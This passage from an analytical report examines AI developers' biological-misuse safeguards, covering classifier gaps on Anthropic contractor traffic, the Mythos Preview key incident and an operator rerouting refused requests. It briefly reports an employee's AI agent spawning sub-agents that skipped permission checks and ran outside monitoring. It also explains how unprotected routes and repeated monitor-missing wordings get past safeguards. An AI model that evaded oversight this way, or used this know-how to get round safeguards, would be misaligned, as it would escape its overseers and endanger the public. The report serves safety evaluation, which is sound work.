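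Sonnet 5 could also have missed cases before any person saw them. It read what people typed but not the models' answers, so, like an input classifier, it could not catch harmful content that appeared only in the answers. If it judged each transcript separately, it could have missed a project spread over many conversations.

The Next Web gives no estimate of how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would miss. Anthropic could estimate this from the red-teaming exercises, since it presumably knows which of them were attempts to get dangerous biological information out of a model. If Sonnet 5 flagged 95% of those, the review would deserve much more trust than if it flagged 30%. Red-teamers would still be easier to catch than real attackers, because they have less reason to disguise what they want.

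### What finding nobody can show

Suppose that the review would have caught every misuser. There were then none among these 50,000 people, but a similar group might still contain some. If a share q of such people would misuse the access, the chance of finding none among n people is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. For 50,000 people, 3/n is 6 in 100,000, so we could be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that.

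A less reliable review gives a weaker limit on the number of misusers. The last column of the table below shows the largest number of misusers for which the review would have had at least a 5% chance of catching none.

| Share of misusers the review catches | Upper limit on the rate in similar groups | Misusers who could have been in this group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 in 100,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 12 in 100,000 | 4 |
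| 10% | 60 in 100,000 | 28 |

Even the lowest of these upper limits, 6 in 100,000, is far too high to be reassuring. It is 200 times Righetti's estimate of 0.3 attempts per million trained biologists a year. If the contractors were as likely to try as those biologists, the chance that the group contained even one attacker in a year would be only about 1.5%. Anthropic would therefore almost certainly have found no attackers, whether or not its classifiers make a difference. To lower the limit to Righetti's figure, it would have to observe ten million people for a year and find no misuse.

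The contractors are also a poor guide to how attackers would behave. They took the job for the pay, and most of them probably did not know that the classifiers were off. They also had good reason to think that Anthropic would read their conversations, since they were hired to produce them. Someone planning an attack who heard that the classifiers were off could have applied for the job to exploit that.

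The expected harm differs greatly between these two kinds of people. The earlier example for science graduates, with its invented gain of one percentage point from sustained help, shows the scale. Suppose that all 50,000 contractors were science graduates who could afford a laboratory, which is surely an overestimate, and that the gap raised their chance of sustained help from 10% to 100%. The gap would then add fewer than two expected deaths a year. A single determined attacker who got hired to exploit it would add about 1,170. Both figures depend on the invented values, but the ratio between them does not. The danger came almost entirely from the chance that such an attacker would learn about the gap, which a review of past conversations cannot measure.

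### Why the rating rose

Contractor traffic still had no classifiers when Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. The company now says that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons was low, rather than very low as the report had said. It rates novel weapons separately. The change is hard to quantify because "very low" and "low" seem to have no strict definition, as thezvi points out about another of the report's ratings.

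The risk rating was raised even though a review found no misuse, because the rating is about what could have happened, and a protection that Anthropic had counted on was missing for eleven months. Anthropic's May 2025 case that its safeguards were sufficient considered customers who might misuse an exemption, but it did not list contractors as a route.

Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security failures in the report, traces this reasoning to Anthropic's familiar premise that an attacker needs weeks of help. But short conversations are weak evidence against such help, because someone could have spread their questions across many of them while doing their normal work. The contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, far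 more than the dozens of queries that Anthropic thinks a non-expert would need.

Anthropic also says the discovery makes it more likely that other such gaps exist. thezvi agrees that this is the right concern, and is struck by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect.

Two other failures in the same report support the worry, although neither involves biology. In both, as with the contractors, a protection was missing and no alarm went off. In the first, an employee's AI agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks and ran outside Anthropic's monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic noticed them only because one deleted many computing jobs. In the second, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data failed for several generations of models.

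Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, which it says it did partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. This does not show that rivals have fewer gaps, since a company that has not looked for gaps would have nothing to disclose. An external review would help. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers over the company, can now request one for the Risk Reports, but had not done so for the August report.

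### Two layers on one switch

Blocking and later review are supposed to back each other up. If each misses 10% of dangerous requests independently, as in the earlier example of two layers, 1% escape both. Now suppose that a single setting turns both off for one request in 100. The share that escapes is then:

1% × 100% + 99% × 1% ≈ 2%

A fault that affects only 1% of requests has doubled the number that escape. Even with perfect classifiers and reviewers, the 1% that bypasses them would still escape.

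This is a simpler shared failure than one jailbreak getting past several similar language models. Using different kinds of classifiers helps against such a jailbreak, but not when the same flag disables them all.

This gap also limits what any test of a classifier can show. The classifiers for Claude Opus 4 blocked 99.7% of attacks in Anthropic's automated tests, but they blocked nothing in the contractors' traffic because they weren't running on it. Outside testers were unlikely to notice, because they usually attack a model through the customer interface, where the classifiers were working. thezvi writes that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route without classifiers and hadn't needed a jailbreak.

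To estimate p, the chance that an attacker gets sustained help, a developer therefore needs to list every route to the model, how many people can use it, and which safeguards apply there. Red-teaming results apply only to the routes where the classifiers run.

Finding an unprotected route should be much easier than finding a jailbreak. Each day, a developer could send through every route a harmless test message that the classifiers always block, and raise an alert if the model answers it. The developer could also count the blocks. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic reports for its newest classifiers, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 blocks, or roughly 200 a day. Nearly all of these would be harmless exchanges blocked by mistake, but a day with no blocks would clearly show that something was wrong. The count works only if it runs separately from the blocking, so that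 one setting cannot turn off both.

### Contractors with a key to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that a few people at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key for models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, a very capable model that Anthropic was offering only to selected partners. It too ran without the biological classifiers on this route, so the contractors had unrestricted use of it.

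The Next Web reports that the contractors did not take the model's weights, reach customer data or break into the company's core networks. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* describes what may be the same incident and reports that Anthropic had no evidence of any effect beyond the vendor's system. According to thezvi, Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

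He agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have wanted a biological weapon. His main worry is distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. The copy could have some of the original's dangerous abilities and none of its safeguards. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic considers a distillation attack successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts and they make the copy measurably better at high-risk tasks. Software with a working key could plausibly collect that many in a few days. Even brief access by people with no interest in weapons could therefore help an attacker much later, through a model that Anthropic does not control.

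Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it and fixed the flaw the same day. By then the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been available through it for about two. The 90 minutes made up less than half a percent of the time the model was reachable, so a faster response would have made almost no difference. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, and detecting it earlier would have made a large difference.

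## What monitoring caught in real use

Anthropic learned of the contractors' access to Mythos Preview only through a tip, but it has found other misuse itself by investigating suspicious accounts and following up on requests its classifiers blocked. OpenAI has also banned people who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. These cases involve real users instead of paid testers, but it is hard to tell how much harm the bans prevented.

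### Five biological cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. Besides hacking, fraud and conventional weapons, it describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. None involved a Fable or Mythos model. Anthropic describes the people as working scientists and does not claim they meant harm. It withholds the names of their institutions and countries.

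| Research | What the classifiers did | How long it ran | Claude's help | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Blocked a grant application in May 2026 | Access resumed within days of a ban | Later, editing of research documents | Banned the accounts, warned authorities and other developers |
| Bird flu in mammals | Blocked this kind of work on stronger models | Several weeks | Planning, data analysis and editing, from weaker models | Banned the user |
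| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Did not block it | About an hour | A complete grant application, from Opus 5 | Banned the account |
| Animal venoms | Largely did not block it | Not stated | A catalogue of venom molecules and software for designing new ones | Banned the account for breaking its rules on location |
| Toxins | Largely did not block it | Not stated | Computer redesign of toxins, and quarterly progress reports | Banned the account for breaking its rules on location |

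The classifiers did not stop the venom and toxin work because Anthropic built them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were designing new molecules that could become either painkillers or poisons. The toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports, which is suspicious, though scientists also have ordinary reasons for secrecy. Anthropic said it banned both users because they were in countries where it does not offer Claude, a rule that would not have applied to someone doing the same work in a supported country.

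The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller's account. More than a dozen unrelated customers shared the account and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The proposed research aimed to weaken a virus, so the classifiers did not block it. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen what makes such a virus dangerous.

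Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Scripps News describes all 35 as potentially concerning, but Anthropic says most were ordinary civilian science and only some could have had a harmful use. Because the search covered selected institutions, the figure does not measure how common such research is among all Claude users.

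### An operator who came back

The chikungunya application described the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Although the classifier had already blocked every related exchange, Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform sent their requests through computers in the United States and used a "zero data retention" service. Because that service does not store conversations, Anthropic could not have searched them later, as it did with its contractors' traffic.

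In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and shared what it knew with governments and the other affected AI developers. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists still reached Claude through services that kept no records.

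The operator had also built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After the ban, it changed the platform to route biology questions to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the operator presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. A classifier designed to detect dangerous biology is unlikely to stop a request about routing software.

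The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude later helped edit documents about it that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain of function. The classifier worked as intended and the investigation exposed a network, but neither seems to have stopped the research. They may have slowed it, but the published facts aren't enough to measure a delay.

### Thousands of messages to weaker models

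The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, with Haiku 4.5. Both are in the company's weakest class. Anthropic argues that the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use the weaker ones, and estimates that they mainly gave clerical help. The research plan was at a very early stage, although the data suggested the group had the viruses in its laboratory.

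This is the report's best evidence that a safeguard reduced the help a real user got. It would be stronger if Anthropic had said how often the researcher tried to use a better model and was blocked. Someone who sends thousands of messages might also choose a small model because it is cheap.

Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4 relied on the assumption that a long project would give the company time to notice. In this case, a user sent thousands of messages over several weeks before Anthropic discovered the activity. The user was an expert researcher whose work looked like ordinary science, so a clumsy novice might have stood out sooner. But someone who needed only 100 answers could have got them all before the company noticed.

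### OpenAI's two stages

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the July 2025 safety report on a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks by itself, similarly assumes that an attacker will question the model persistently for weeks or months. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, infers from this that OpenAI can feasibly detect an attacker and step in.

Two automated stages check all of ChatGPT Agent's traffic. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reports that a flag halts the task and starts a second review. OpenAI's launch statement, quoted in the blog post *GPT agent is standing by*, lists "always-on classifiers and reasoning monitors" among the safeguards. OpenAI also uses its rules on biological content to pick out accounts for staff to examine. It can then ban the user and, in extreme cases, tell the police.

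An example with invented numbers shows why a developer would want two stages. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. The first stage flags 90% of the attackers and one in 10,000 of everyone else, or 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. If the second stage clears 99% of the innocent people and none of the attackers, staff have about 190 accounts to read, and nearly half belong to attackers.

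Real attackers are probably much rarer. Righetti's estimates imply fewer than three attempts worldwide each year to cause an epidemic. With three attackers among the 100 million users, the same system would leave about 37 innocent people for each attacker it found. So even a very accurate monitor would flag mostly innocent people.

*ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives OpenAI's own test results. Refusal training prevented harmful answers to 88% of the requests in one test set and 97% in another. The monitor scored 84% on a third set. Sophisticated users may have more success than these figures suggest, according to the post.

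If the monitor catches 84% of dangerous requests and its misses are independent, it will miss three in a row only 0.4% of the time, so it would almost certainly detect someone who needed dozens of answers. However, a person who finds a wording that the monitor misses can keep using it. The chance of detecting that person at all could then be 84%, and it would rise little with more questions.

### Hundreds of questions to ChatGPT

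In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons after an upgrade in summer 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). ChatGPT gave some of them step-by-step instructions that employees thought a high-school student could follow. Specialists in biology and terrorism later read the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users.

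OpenAI found these people, but in at least some cases only after they had their answers. This may be partly because of how it defines dangerous biology. In the July 2025 rules, the "high risk" category for research with both good and bad uses covers only agents that reproduce, such as viruses, because those could cause an epidemic. Poisons do not reproduce, so a monitor designed around epidemics could let through many questions about them. But OpenAI has a separate category for work that is plainly about weapons, and the press accounts do not say which rules it applied.

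The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, to avoid obstructing health researchers. It also reports, citing the Journal, that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, although employees kept finding problematic answers.

Accurate answers alone do not establish uplift, and Pearl thinks reliable books are probably more dangerous than chatbots for now. The laboratory trial is less reassuring about poisons, because some may take less skill to make than a virus. But most poisonings would harm far fewer people than an epidemic. Questions about poisons could therefore have a larger Δ and a much smaller H in the formula for residual risk.

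Most of the people who asked were probably not planning an attack. Hundreds of people asked, far more than the handful of attempts a year that Righetti expects, even allowing for the difference between poisons and epidemics. Some may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot. According to Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the Journal's article, users also asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions, and people who knew about those exchanges could not tell whether they were real attempts or tests.

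### Bans without police reports

OpenAI did not tell the authorities about the users it banned. It told the Journal that it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. A Ukrainian news report, Glavcom's *ChatGPT видавав інструкції зі створення біозброї сотням користувачів*, adds that staff review messages that threaten other people and may contact the police.

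One of the banned accounts makes that threshold look too high. According to another Romanian summary, Antena 3's *WSJ*, a user received detailed instructions for making a poison and then said he intended to kill his parents. Mediafax reports only that he mentioned killing them. If he did state a plan, he had named his intended victims and already had instructions, so banning his account did nothing to protect them.

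The same problem arose in a case that did not involve CBRN weapons. In February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the year before over violent content. It had considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. The ban did not prevent the attack, and nobody can know whether a police report would have.

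People remember this ban because an attack followed it. For each banned user who attacks someone, there may be hundreds who never hurt anyone, and their conversations may have looked much the same at the time. If a developer reported everyone it flagged, the police could receive dozens of mistaken reports for each useful one. Police would investigate innocent people, and others might stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot that could have urged them to get help.

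Even with these drawbacks, the threshold for acting should depend on the kind of threat. A one in 40 chance that a user is planning an attack is far too low to justify an arrest, but it could justify a discreet police check if the attack might kill thousands of people. Waiting for proof that an attack is imminent makes little sense for a biological weapon, which someone might spend months preparing.

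American federal law leaves the decision to the companies. DonanımHaber's Turkish account of a *Wall Street Journal* article describes a bill, introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026, that would require developers of advanced models to report safety incidents involving CBRN threats to the Commerce Department within seven days. Seven days could be too long when a user has just threatened his family, and the report would go to the Commerce Department rather than the police. The bill would be more useful for showing how often CBRN incidents happen.

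### From a closed account to a prevented attack

In its section on conventional weapons, Anthropic defines "disrupted" as having banned every account it could link to the people involved. This measures what the company did, while the harm prevented depends on what those people would have done next:

deaths prevented = attackers among those banned × help still to come × chance that the ban holds × deaths per attack

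Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer bans 100 people, one of whom is planning an attack that would kill 10,000. Over the whole project, the model's help would raise that person's chance of success by one percentage point. The ban comes halfway through, when further help would add another half a point, and there is a 70% chance that the person returns under a new name or finds an equally good model. The 100 bans then prevent 15 expected deaths. Catching that person at the start and keeping them away from any comparable model would have prevented 100 expected deaths.

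In the chikungunya case, the ban lasted only days. The timing of a ban also matters. A group in northern Yemen used Claude while developing guided rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and Claude wrote some of the group's guidance software. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. It had also tested a rocket, apparently unsuccessfully, and then asked Claude to help find out why the test failed.

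The first factor in the formula is even less certain, because Anthropic does not claim that any of the five biology users was an attacker. Its report compares their situation with that of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in that position today could answer every question honestly and still be working on a weapon. But this could be true of almost any research at a state institute, so the possibility alone does not make a project suspicious.

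The published cases are also a poor sample of attackers in general, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones it had found. All five involved efforts to hide a user's location or identity, which gave the company a warning sign to look for besides the biological content. A novice in a supported country who used a real name and a credit card, the kind of person the original classifiers are meant to stop, would not have shown that sign.

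A developer could roughly estimate how many suspicious users it misses by comparing two separate detection methods. Suppose one method finds 20 suspicious users, another finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The second method caught a quarter of the users the first one found. If it also catches a quarter of all such users, its 15 imply a total of about 60. The two methods together found 30, so about 30 remain undetected. The true number is probably higher, because someone careful enough to escape one method is more likely to escape the other.

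### What monitoring adds to blocking

Monitoring can connect requests that look harmless one at a time. The Yemeni group split its work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole plan. In another case from Anthropic's report, a buyer in Russia used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for price quotes. Each request was mundane, but together they described a way around European trade controls. Biological projects also involve buying equipment and materials, so monitoring could expose such a project even if the person never asked a forbidden question.

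Developers can use the patterns that monitoring finds to adjust when the model refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse a wider range of biology and other sensitive requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. These users get less help but may stay on accounts the company can still watch, whereas the company would have to find a banned user again if they returned under another name. If the flag is wrong, however, an honest scientist gets worse answers without knowing why.

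Deterrence is harder to observe, because people who give up when they expect a developer to notice them leave no trace in its records. The records therefore make deterrence look weaker than it is. Some people adapt to monitoring instead of giving up. The bird flu researcher used a private email service and a disguised location, and the chikungunya platform's operator treated Anthropic's blocks as a technical problem to solve for its customers. A lone attacker without such a supplier might be easier to discourage.

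After Anthropic discovered that the chikungunya platform used a competitor's model as a fallback, it could alert other developers, who could then look for the same accounts. The operator still found permissive models later. Such warnings could work better if companies shared signs of misuse quickly and routinely, but a user wrongly suspected by one company would then also be under suspicion on every major chatbot.

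Warning the authorities could prevent even the harm an attacker could do without the model. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success alone and a 3% chance with a chatbot. Blocking every answer lowers the risk by at most one percentage point. If the attacker's questions lead the police to the laboratory in time, the whole 3% risk is removed. Anthropic makes a related argument that developers can see signs of dangerous research that governments cannot. Monitoring could therefore leave the world safer than if the attacker had never used a chatbot, but only if someone recognises the danger and reports it.
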